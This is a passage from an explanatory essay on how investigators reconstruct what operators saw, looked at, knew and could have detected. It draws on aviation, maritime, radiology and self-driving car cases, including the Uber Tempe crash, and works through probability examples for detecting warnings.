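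The BEA recommended that regulators require recorders to store the position of the flight director bars and the flight information on the right-hand displays. It also recommended that regulators consider recording every source of airspeed and attitude data, and called for an image recorder covering the whole instrument panel. It noted that investigators had made many such recommendations in the previous ten years, but that there had been no real progress.

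### Rules for recording displays

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, now requires some aeroplanes to carry a crash-protected recorder that stores what the electronic displays showed the crew and how the crew used switches and selectors. The recorder must keep at least the last two hours, as images or in another electronic form. This standard, in Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, applies to aeroplanes weighing more than 27 tonnes at take-off if the manufacturer applied for approval of the type on or after 1 January 2023. For aeroplanes between 5.7 and 27 tonnes, ICAO only recommends the recorder.

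The date refers to the design, not the individual aircraft, so a newly built aeroplane of an older type is exempt. Approval of a new airliner usually takes five years or more, so in 2026 the standard still does not cover the airliners that most passengers fly on.

Ships have been recording some of their screens for longer. The International Maritime Organization's current performance standard, which covers voyage data recorders installed since July 2014, requires the recorder to save what the radar displays show, and the electronic chart if the ship has one. The accompanying technical standard requires an image at least every 15 seconds.

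This interval limits what investigators can establish. Suppose a recorder saves an image every T seconds and a warning stays on the screen for d seconds, where d is less than T. If the timing of the warning is unrelated to that of the images, the chance that an image includes it is d/T. With a 15-second interval, a six-second warning has a 40% chance of appearing in the record, so its absence is weak evidence that the screen never showed it. For longer events, investigators can establish only a range for the duration. A radar target that appears in n consecutive images, but not in the image before or after, was on the screen for between (n − 1)T and (n + 1)T seconds. With the same 15-second interval, a target that appears in four images was on the screen for between 45 and 75 seconds.

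Which screens are recorded matters as much as the recording interval. Radar images from the Royal Majesty would have shown the map and the range setting, but not the letters SOL and DR on the GPS receiver.

### The dispute over cockpit cameras

The NTSB has recommended cockpit image recorders for airliners since 2000. The Air France case illustrates why investigators want them. Calculation can leave doubt about what a display showed, and it cannot recover a switch position or a gesture that no sensor recorded.

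Pilots' unions have consistently opposed cockpit image recorders. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in the world, argues that existing recorders provide enough information to determine the cause of an accident, and that airlines would do better to spend the money on recording more and better data. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations doubts that anyone could keep the images confidential, given the public demand for them. American law forbids the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice or video recordings, but it does not bind other countries or prevent leaks. The BEA took this concern seriously, and when it called for image recorders it also called for very strict rules on who may read the recordings.

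The argument over cockpit cameras revived in 2025 after Air India Flight 171 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad in June, killing 260 people. According to India's preliminary report, published in July, the two engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position about a second apart. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. Who had moved the switches remained unanswered, which advocates of cameras could cite in their favour. Willie Walsh, head of the airlines' trade body IATA, said that month that video would probably have helped the investigators considerably. Within days, *The Wall Street Journal* published details of the cockpit conversation that the preliminary report had left out, attributing them to people familiar with US officials' early assessment. Pilots could cite this leak in arguing against cameras.

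Part of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of recorder as one. In the Turkish Airlines and Air France cases, the missing information concerned instruments, and a device that saved the images sent to the screens could have supplied most of it without filming anyone. The unions' privacy objection has little force against such a device, though the cost of fitting it to older aircraft remains. At Ahmedabad, data from the switches could show when they moved but not who moved them. To see that, investigators would have needed a camera with a view of the pilots' hands. ICAO's guidance allows for cameras that leave out the crew's heads and shoulders, but the pilots might still be identifiable because each has an assigned seat.

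## Recovering where the operator looked

Even a complete reconstruction of the displays does not show where the operator was looking. The investigators of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 knew that both main displays had shown the low speed, but they had no record of where the three pilots had looked.

If a camera or an eye tracker was running, investigators can study the operator's own gaze. Otherwise they can put other people in a simulator and measure theirs. Simulator measurements can show where trained people usually look in that situation, but they cannot prove where the operator in the accident looked, however many people take part. People in a simulator also know they are being watched and expect something to go wrong. A sign that most of them still miss is therefore probably hard to notice in service, and even one that most of them notice may be easy to miss during routine work.

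### How eye tracking works

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film it. Software finds the pupil and the spot of light reflected from the front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to that spot. To convert the shift into a gaze position, the tracker needs calibration, in which the person looks at several points whose positions are known. If u and v are the horizontal and vertical shifts, one common method calculates the horizontal gaze position as

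x = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃uv + a₄u² + a₅v²

and uses a similar equation for the vertical position. Each equation has six unknown coefficients, so the software needs at least six calibration points. Any extra points help to show how large the remaining error is. The error grows if the person's glasses slip, so careful researchers check the calibration again at the end.

Researchers usually state an eye tracker's error as an angle. At a viewing distance d, an error of θ moves the measured position by d × tan θ. For someone sitting 80 centimetres from a panel, a one-degree error moves it by about 1.4 centimetres. If two readings on the panel are only a centimetre apart, the tracking data cannot reliably show which one the person was looking at.

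The eye moves across a panel in jumps, resting at each place, often for a fifth of a second or more. Each rest is called a fixation and is the basic unit of eye-tracking data. A tracker that takes 50 samples a second records about ten during a fixation of a fifth of a second. The software counts a run of samples as a fixation if they stay close enough together for long enough, so a longer minimum duration discards more of the short glances.

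Analysts then divide the scene into areas of interest, such as the airspeed scale or the mode display, and assign each fixation to one of them. Investigators need to know whether the person looked at the right area while the sign was there. Many studies report only the share of time spent on each area, which is of limited use for this, because a pilot could look at the mode display often during a flight and still not look at it in the ten seconds after an important change. Investigators also need to separate glances elsewhere from gaps in the data, since trackers lose the eye during blinks and sometimes in strong sunlight.

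### Looking without noticing

In 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published a simulator study of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots. Each pilot flew a one-hour scenario that included difficult events involving the automation. The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze and behaviour and assessed how well they understood the system. The pilots monitored basic flight data much more than the indications of the automation's mode. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode on its own.

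In other cases the pilots processed the mode indication too superficially to understand what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed the problems partly to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to observe and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge. A pilot who never looks at the word RETARD may behave the same way as one who reads it and thinks of an ordinary descent, but a more conspicuous display would mainly help the first.

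Mumaw and Billman cite this study in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* as evidence that looking at an indication may not ensure awareness or understanding. They add that an operator may be aware of information without having looked at it. For example, a pilot can hear a colleague read out the speed or notice movement at the edge of vision.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a more striking case from Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), who asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. The radiologists spent an average of 5.8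 seconds on the images that contained it.

One objection is that a gorilla has no medical meaning, so a radiologist loses nothing by ignoring it. The gorilla was also dark, while the nodules were bright. Later researchers therefore used findings that matter to a patient. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, covers five radiology studies, including some that used such findings. In one of these, 66% of radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a large breast mass. When the researchers asked a second group to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. An investigator therefore needs to know what the operator was looking for, as well as where they were looking.

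It is less clear whether expertise helps. Untrained volunteers missed Drew's gorilla even more often than the radiologists did. But in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint-matching task and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. They interpret this as a sign of skill, because experts filter out what is irrelevant to the task. If they are right, a reviewer cannot assume that an experienced operator would have been more likely to notice something outside the task.

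### Eye tracking in official investigations

The BEA, which investigated the Air France crash, used eye tracking to study go-arounds, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. Pilots' accounts and several accidents had pointed to the same problems, but the BEA noted that investigators had found them hard to prove for lack of factual data. For its *Study on Aeroplane State Awareness during Go-Around* (2013), the BEA filmed crews in simulators, with both pilots wearing eye trackers.

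*Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring's Aircraft State Awareness During Go-Around Execution* reports on 12 crews who had to make an unexpected go-around. Most made errors, including serious deviations from the flight path, and cross-checking did not always catch them. The results weaken the argument that only careless pilots lose track of the aircraft at such moments, although 12 crews are too few to give a precise error rate. The study cannot show where the crew in any earlier accident looked.

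Simulator recordings can also test experts' opinions about where a pilot should look. *Expectations vs. observations* reports interviews with ten flight instructors about how they expected pilots to behave and use their eyes during a go-around, and compares their answers with 32 eye-tracking recordings from simulator sessions. Accident investigators could make the same comparison, because an instructor called as an expert may describe a scan that few working pilots perform.

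### The proposal to record gaze in flight

*The Neuroergonomics of Aircraft Cockpits* (Peysakhovich, Lefrançois and colleagues, 2018) proposed bringing eye tracking into airliners in four stages. Instructors would first use it on the ground to train pilots and analyse their performance. Aircraft would then add pilots' gaze during flight to the data in their flight recorders. In the third stage, the cockpit would adapt its displays and warnings to where the pilots were looking. In the fourth, the aircraft itself could respond, even by taking control.

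Only the training stage has made much progress. *Monitoring eye movements in real flight conditions for flight training purpose*, by Dehais, Juaneda and Peysakhovich, recorded seven pilots flying circuits and basic manoeuvres in a light aircraft, which shows that wearing a tracker in a real aircraft is feasible, at least on a small scale. But the ICAO standard for display recorders does not require eye tracking. Gaze recording would also revive and sharpen the dispute over cockpit cameras, because it would record each pilot's attention in detail, including lapses that caused no harm.

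### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own driving system. A camera was filming the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was alone in the car and whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The table combines data from Uber's system with the video of Vasquez, as set out in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

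| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that this "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
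| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez steers | Steers left |

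The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. Uber's system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It gave Vasquez no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact. Without it, Vasquez could have detected the danger in time only by watching the road.

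Her glance before the crash was one of many. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the console 34% of the time. The longest look, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Tempe police separately counted 204 downward looks in 11.8 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

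The camera recorded the general direction of Vasquez's gaze but not exactly what she was looking at, and the bottom of the console was out of view. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet used to supervise the system. The tablet's data show that she did not touch it near the time of the crash, but she could still have been reading it. Other evidence is harder to reconcile with what she said. She was looking towards an area below the tablet, where the video had shown her placing a phone before the drive. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. She could have been only listening to it, but police noted that she sometimes appeared to smirk or laugh while looking down.

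This question matters for blame, because Uber prohibited operators from using phones and required them to supervise the system, but much less for whether she could have seen Herzberg, since her eyes were off the road either way.

People are also unreliable at reporting where they looked. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes another Uber operator, Adam Caplinger, who reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember. He said his eyes had gone to his phone "a lot more" than he realized. An operator whose account conflicts with the video may therefore be mistaken rather than lying.

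To judge what an attentive driver could have done, the NTSB considered where such a driver would have been looking, as well as when the sensors detected Herzberg. At detection, the car was on a curve, where drivers do not usually scan beyond their own lane. It left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet away, as Herzberg entered the lane next to the car's. She would then have been within an attentive driver's normal scan. The NTSB calculated that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of that moment, and put the total time available at two to four seconds.

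The NTSB's figure appears to be too low. A driver who waits t seconds at speed v and then brakes with deceleration a covers a total distance of

D = vt + v²/(2a)

At 44 mph and the 0.92 g of braking that police measured, the car needs about 70 feet to stop. That leaves about 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds, before the operator has to brake. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, although a braking car travels less far in that time than one at constant speed. Correcting this strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

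The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was visually distracted by her phone. It called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. It listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had moved from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. It could have reviewed the inward-facing videos but rarely did, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. In checks between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. When it resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that alerts the operator and notifies a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

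Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, but that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether a competent operator would have avoided the crash.

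### Why the road video misled viewers

Many people first judged the crash from a video of the road that police released within days. In it, Herzberg seems to emerge from darkness a second or two before the car reaches her. Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been difficult to avoid because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". Her department later called the crash "entirely avoidable".

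The video showed when Herzberg became visible to the camera, which was much later than a person could have seen her. A simple camera uses one exposure for the whole picture. If the exposure is too short for the darker areas, they turn black, and no one can recover the detail from the video. A driver's eyes adapt to the dark and can pick out detail in dim areas even with a street lamp or headlight beam in view. A second camera, part of Uber's driving system, also showed Herzberg only about two seconds before impact, but their agreement does not make either camera a good substitute for human vision.

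Four nights after the crash, police repeated the scene under the same lighting. An officer in similar dark clothing stood at the edge of the road with a bicycle, and another drove the Volvo towards her at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing her when the car was 637 feet from the impact site. NTSB investigators who were present also found the road much brighter than in the video, and their sight-line analysis found nothing blocking the view of Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds. The test shows that a driver could see a person there, but not that a driver would notice one at that distance, because the officer drove slowly and knew what to look for.

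Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019) reports that consultants working for the police went further, concluding that Vasquez could have recognised a person crossing from 1,700 feet away, even without headlights. That distance describes what the light and eyesight allowed, since at 45 mph the car was still about 26 seconds from that spot, well before Herzberg was in its path. The consultants also stated that all the street lamps had been working, whereas the NTSB reported one out, 158 feet beyond the crash site. This probably made little difference, because the nearest lamps on both sides of the road were working. The consultants could not explain why the video was so dark.

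*Phoenix New Times* made its own video of the road, which came out much brighter. That is a reason to be cautious about the first video, but the brighter one doesn't establish what Vasquez could have seen, because a camera can also make a scene look brighter than it does to the eye. Unlike the operator, viewers of any recording can also pause it, replay it and look straight at the place where they know something will happen.

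### What gaze data can prove

The radiology experiment shows why looking at something is weak evidence of noticing it. Four of the 24 radiologists reported the gorilla, and another 12 looked directly at it but did not report it. Assuming the four also looked directly at it, 16 looked and four of them noticed. Learning that a radiologist had looked would therefore raise the estimated chance of noticing only from 17% to 25%. On the same assumption, none of the eight who did not look directly at the gorilla noticed it, so learning that someone had not looked would be much more informative.

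A missing fixation is strongest as evidence when the sign has fine detail, because sharp vision covers only a degree or two around the point of gaze. People cannot read a small mode label or a line of an AI agent's output without looking at or very near it. They can notice a flashing light or a large movement at the edge of vision, so a missing fixation is weaker evidence for those signs. The inference also requires a tracker accurate enough to distinguish the sign from its neighbours, with no gap in the data while the sign was visible. Even then, the operator may have learned the same thing from a sound or a colleague.

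A fixation is stronger evidence that the operator took in what they saw if an appropriate response follows it. Vasquez steered away about a second after looking up, so she had evidently recognised the danger by then. If a pilot looks at a mode display and carries on as before, they may not have taken it in, may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and seen no reason to act.

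## Recovering what the operator knew and expected

To find out why an operator looked at a warning and did not respond, investigators need evidence of what the operator knew and expected at the time. They can interview the operator or infer this from records. Where possible they do both, because an operator's memory can change once they know the outcome.

### Why the same display can mean different things

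On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast. The aircraft shook and smoke reached the flight deck. The crew throttled back the undamaged right engine and then shut it down. The left engine failed as they descended to land, and the aircraft hit a motorway embankment near Kegworth, killing 47 people.

The panel had a vibration gauge for each engine, but the captain said afterwards that he rarely looked at them because he thought they gave false readings. Plant (2015), in *Investigations into Aeronautical Decision Making using the Perceptual Cycle Model*, traces this belief to the captain's experience on other aircraft types, which he had flown for more than 13,000 hours. He had only 23 hours on this type, whose gauges were more reliable. The airline covered the new instruments in a one-day course, and no simulator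 had them yet, so pilots were likely to see an abnormal reading for the first time in flight, while an engine was failing.

Past false alarms change what a reading is worth. If a fault occurs on a proportion p of flights, and the gauge reads high on a proportion h of those flights and a proportion f of normal ones, then

P(fault | high reading) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a fault and the gauge catches 95% of faults. If it also reads high on 2% of normal flights, a high reading means a real fault only about 5% of the time. If it reads high on only 0.01% of normal flights, a high reading means a real fault about 90% of the time. A high reading looks the same on both gauges, and a pilot who learned to ignore the worse gauge may keep ignoring the better one.

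This explains the captain's habit better than it explains his decision that night. The shaking and smoke had already made a fault very likely, and he had to work out which engine it was in. If he had first thought the two engines equally likely to be faulty, a high reading on the left gauge would have raised the probability that the fault was in the left engine to about 98%, even with the worse gauge in the example.

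People's goals also affect what they notice and how they respond, and those goals can conflict. Anaesthetists, for example, want plenty of time to examine a patient before surgery but have to fit in with other people's schedules (Dekker's example). Organisations seldom write down how staff should settle such conflicts, so Dekker suggests looking at what happened on previous occasions. For instance, pilots may be more willing to take off in poor weather if their airline has reacted badly to delays.

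People can also know something and not think of it when they need it. Dekker calls this inert knowledge, and considers it a particular risk when people learn material in neat chunks, from books or computer courses, but have to apply it in changing situations. Interviews can miss this problem because a question can itself bring the knowledge to mind. If an interviewer asked an officer of the Royal Majesty what SOL and DR meant, a correct answer would show that he had learned the meaning, but not that he would have thought of it while plotting a position.

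### Interviewing the operator

Gary Klein and colleagues published the critical decision method in 1989 as a way of studying how experienced people make decisions in unusual situations. The interviewer takes the person through the same event several times, in more detail each time. Plant describes four stages:

1. Choose an incident and hear a brief account of it from beginning to end. After an accident, the incident is already fixed.
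2. Build a timeline. The interviewee corrects it and fills in gaps, and the two of them mark the points where the interviewee's understanding changed or an action affected what followed.
3. Go through the timeline again with detailed questions, called probes. These cover what the person saw and heard, what information they used and how far they trusted it, what they were trying to achieve, what past cases it reminded them of, and what else they considered doing.
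4. Ask "what if" questions, which change some detail of the event to find out what the decision depended on.

The full method repeats the probes for every event on the timeline, while a shorter version uses them once for the whole incident. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, guidance from the US healthcare research agency, recommends that the timeline include physical events, such as alarms, and what the interviewee thought and perceived. Investigators should mark the two differently, because a log can confirm that an alarm occurred but not what the interviewee was thinking.

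Interviews can reveal cues that a reviewer would not find in manuals or official procedures. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see from her window. If she could not see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., she expected that pilots would be unable to take off until after lunch.

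England's Maternity and Newborn Safety Investigations programme has its own question set, which draws partly on Klein and Dekker. *Local rationality questions* (Roe, 2024) groups the questions under the situation, decision making, preparedness, communication and thinking ahead, and gives a reason for many of them. Interviewers ask staff how they would have described the situation to a colleague at that point, what they were focusing on, and what they expected to happen. Roe advises against using the word "mistake" with staff.

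A few of Roe's questions, such as what training or information might have helped, invite hindsight. The answers may help prevent another accident, but they are poor evidence of what the person was thinking, so an interviewer should leave these questions until the end.

The table adapts questions from Plant, Hoffman and Roe to a single moment, when the captain at Kegworth first felt the aircraft shake.

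| Question | What it is meant to find out |
|---|---|
| What were you doing just before the shaking started? | His task and goal |
| What did you see, hear, smell or feel? | What he noticed without prompting |
| If a colleague had walked in then, how would you have described the situation? | His understanding at that moment |
| What did you expect to happen next? | His expectations |
| How did you work out which engine it was, and where did that information come from? | The evidence he used |
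| Did it remind you of anything you had dealt with before? | The experience he drew on |
| What else did you consider doing? | Whether he saw a choice at all |
| How do you normally use the vibration gauges? | His habits and his trust in the instrument |
| What if the cabin crew had reported flames on the left? | What might have changed his mind |

The gauges come up only in the eighth question. If the interviewer mentioned them earlier, the captain would learn that they mattered and might come to believe that he had considered them.

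### Replaying recordings

Interviewers can also prompt people's memory by playing them recordings of the event, which psychologists call cued recall. Adaptive Capacity Labs, a firm that studies software incidents, uses chat logs and audio and video transcripts to prompt people in interviews and to cross-check their accounts. Prompting can bring back details the person would not otherwise have mentioned. It can also correct a false memory, as when Uber's managers showed Adam Caplinger the video of himself typing.

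Replay can also distort memory. St. Jacques and Schacter (2013) had people wear a camera on a museum tour, then later showed them photographs from their own tour and from a different tour of the same museum. Photographs that closely matched their original experience improved their memory of what they had seen, but viewing the photographs also made them more likely to "recognise" stops they had never visited. A replay that combines every display, or shows the room from a ceiling camera, carries a similar risk because it includes views the operator never had.

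Memory can also change without any replay. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. An operator who says "I had a feeling something was wrong" may therefore be reporting an impression formed after the accident. The statement is more credible if the operator did something at the time that fits it, such as asking a colleague or rechecking a reading.

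Interviewers can limit these problems by asking for the operator's unaided account before replaying anything. They can then replay only what the operator could have seen or heard, pause before each decision, and ask what the operator expected next. They should also note whether each statement came before or after the replay.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed as it approached. But the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded radar data showing that the airliner climbed continuously after take-off. The airliner was at about 12,000 feet shortly before the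 ship fired.

The military inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, accepted the recorded data, which agreed with information from another American ship, the USS Sides. The data showed where the aircraft was, but the inquiry still had to explain why people had reported a descent. It suggested that after an early report identified the aircraft as an F-14, a crew member unconsciously distorted the data to fit an expected attack, which it called "scenario fulfillment". The equipment made such distortion easier because the large screens did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude as a number on a small display and compare successive readings.

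A later explanation is that someone read out real figures for the wrong aircraft. The combat system had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and given the old number to a distant American aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who entered the old number would have seen a falling altitude. To decide between the explanations, investigators would need to know which track each operator had selected. If the operators had the right track selected throughout, this explanation is wrong.

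The early report of an F-14 also conflicted with the recorded data. A crew member said he had seen a military identification code, but the recording contained only the airliner's civilian code. The inquiry concluded that he had probably seen the military code, because he had left his equipment set to interrogate the area around Bandar Abbas airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. If the investigators had trusted the recording over his testimony, they would have rejected a report that was probably true and missed a likely reason for the misidentification.

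### When nobody can interview the operator

If the operator is dead or refuses to talk, investigators have to infer the operator's knowledge and goals from other evidence. They can still use Dekker's clues to goals, such as the stage of the work. They can also use the operator's role, because the pilot who is flying and the pilot who is monitoring have different standard tasks. But these clues show only what someone in that position would usually have been trying to do. Words spoken at the time, especially predictions or questions, are stronger evidence about the individual, as are later actions such as a sudden correction.

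It is harder to tell what an operator knew or expected when they did nothing. In May 2016, a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a truck that was crossing the road. The NTSB learned from the car's data that he was using its adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, and he took no evasive action. He may not have seen the truck, or he may have seen it and expected the car to brake. *Driver error or designer error* (Banks, Plant and Stanton) analyses this crash and argues that the system's design deserves more of the blame than the driver. That may be right under either explanation, but the data do not establish what he expected the car to do.

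Banks and colleagues use the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in 1976. In this model, a person's existing knowledge, organised into patterns called schemata, produces expectations about what will happen. These expectations direct what the person does and looks for, and what they find updates their knowledge. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) says that errors can arise in this cycle when the wrong schema is active, or when the person has too little experience to have formed a complete one.

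Plant applied the model to Kegworth using only the official accident report. She marked passages as describing the crew's knowledge, their actions or information in the world, and then arranged them in a cycle. The crew thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin. On other aircraft the captain had flown, this would have suggested a fault in the right engine, so they throttled it back. The shaking and smoke then stopped, by coincidence, and the symptoms remained reduced for 20 minutes, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis. Passengers and cabin attendants had seen signs of fire on the left, but nobody told the pilots.

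Three colleagues also coded 33 passages from the report, and their labels matched the originals 80 to 86% of the time. This agreement is good evidence that different people can apply the labels consistently, but it does not test whether the captain held the beliefs that Plant attributes to him. His distrust of the gauges is better supported, because he described it himself. Kegworth therefore shows what an analyst can do without a new interview, but not how well the method works when nobody has interviewed the operator.

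### Whether any action can be made to "make sense"

Critics of the local rationality principle can object that investigators will always find a way to make sense of an action. Adaptive Capacity Labs is open to this objection because it argues, as Dekker does, that the action would not have happened if it had not made sense. This argument is circular if the action is the only evidence for the belief that explains it. For example, an investigator could say that a pilot ignored a gauge because he distrusted it, when the only evidence of his distrust is that he ignored it.

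Taken literally, the principle also has counterexamples. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied why pilots of B-17 bombers were retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The switches for the two were identical and next to each other. Read and colleagues note that people who made such errors were often as perplexed by them as the psychologists were. The actions did not make sense to the pilots even at the time, because the pilots had not intended them. Chapanis solved the problem by putting a small wheel on one control and a wedge on the other. An investigator who insisted on finding a goal behind the action would have missed the cause, which was how easily the switches could be confused.

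Dekker replies that investigators leave a trail that others can "follow, verify, and debate". He calls any such account an approximation, open to revision, and quotes David Woods as saying that we can be more confident in it if it explains all the known data without leaving anomalies. This only partly answers the objection, because investigators can leave a clear trail and still reach an explanation that would have fitted whatever the operator did. The account also has to predict something that the investigator did not use to build it.

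The explanation for the captain's behaviour at Kegworth makes several predictions that could fail:

- He should have neglected the vibration gauges on earlier, uneventful flights too. If colleagues remember him checking them regularly, distrust is a poor explanation.
- In a simulator, pilots who have never used unreliable gauges should consult the new ones more often than pilots with his background. If both groups ignore them equally, the display may be the problem.
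- If he was satisfied that he had shut down the damaged engine, the voice recording should not contain him repeatedly doubting the choice.

A survey of the airline's pilots after the crash gives some support to an explanation based on the display. Plant reports that 64% thought the new instruments were not effective at drawing attention to changes, and 74% preferred the old ones. But the pilots knew about the accident when they gave these opinions of the display's design, and their answers do not show that the captain's distrust was typical.

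An explanation may also fit one part of an event better than another. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the crew's familiarity with the word RETARD does not by itself explain why nobody reacted to the low airspeed. An investigator could add that the crew trusted the autothrottle to restore the speed, but that claim needs its own evidence, such as how closely other crews watch the airspeed when the autothrottle is on.

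## Judging whether the failure could have been detected in time

Whether a competent colleague would have caught a failure is a separate question from why the operator missed it. To answer it, investigators can use the five links between a failure and the operator's response as a test. The sign must have been in the records, on a display in front of this operator, somewhere a competent person would look, distinguishable from normal operation using what the operator knew, and early enough to act on.

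The test helps narrow disputes about whether operators should have noticed a failure. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS screen showed the letters SOL and DR for about 33 hours, so the officers had ample time to act. Any remaining dispute has to be about where a competent officer would have looked and how he would have interpreted the letters.

Unlike the other four conditions, the one about records concerns the evidence available to investigators rather than the operator's chances of detecting the failure. Operators can see things that no machine stores, so a gap in the records should make investigators less certain of their answer but should not count for or against the operator.

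Research on AI has led to a similar list. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring as a search for cues, which must be available in time, noticed and correctly interpreted. They add that a person can intervene only if they are able to act and a suitable action is feasible. Being able to act includes having the authority, so an overseer who sees an AI agent deleting files, with minutes to spare, still cannot intervene if they have no permission to stop it.

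### Why the answer should be a probability

A competent operator may catch a warning on one shift and miss the same warning on the next because they happened to be looking elsewhere. "Detectable" is therefore a matter of degree, and investigators can estimate it by multiplying:

P(detected in time) = P(displayed) × P(looked at in time, if displayed) × P(recognised, if looked at)

If each of these probabilities is 80%, the result is 51%. A reviewer who considers the steps one at a time may find each likely and wrongly conclude that detection was likely too.

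Investigators rarely know these probabilities exactly, so they also need to give a range, much as the BEA kept two possible histories for the right-hand airspeed display on Air France Flight 447. The range reflects the investigators' own uncertainty, separate from the variation among competent people that the probability measures.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator supervises several machines and checks one panel for 10 seconds every 120 seconds. A warning line appears on the panel and stays visible for 45 seconds. The operator sees it if it appears during a check or less than 45 seconds before the next one. Those moments make up 55 of every 120 seconds, so the chance that a check overlaps the warning is

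(d + l) / T = (45 + 10) / 120 = 0.46

where d is how long the warning stays visible, l is the length of a check, and T is the time from the start of one check to the start of the next. If operators who see the line recognise what it means 60% of the time, the chance of detection is 0.28.

Now suppose the damage becomes irreversible 30 seconds after the line appears, and stopping the machine takes 18 seconds. Only the first 12 seconds leave time to act, and the chance of detection in time falls to

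(12 + 10) / 120 × 0.6 = 0.11

The warning was on the screen for 45 seconds but could have helped only during the first 12. A reviewer who sees the 45 seconds in the log may think this was plenty of time.

The calculation assumes that:

- the warning's timing is unrelated to the operator's routine;
- any overlap, however brief, is enough to read the line;
- an operator who recognises the line does so immediately;
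- nothing else, such as a sound or a colleague, draws attention to it.

If reading the line takes three seconds, a check has to overlap the time it is displayed by at least that long. This removes three seconds at each end and lowers the chance of detection from 0.11 to (12 + 10 − 6) / 120 × 0.6 = 0.08. If a tone brought the operator's eyes to the panel within the 12 seconds nine times out of ten, the chance would rise to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

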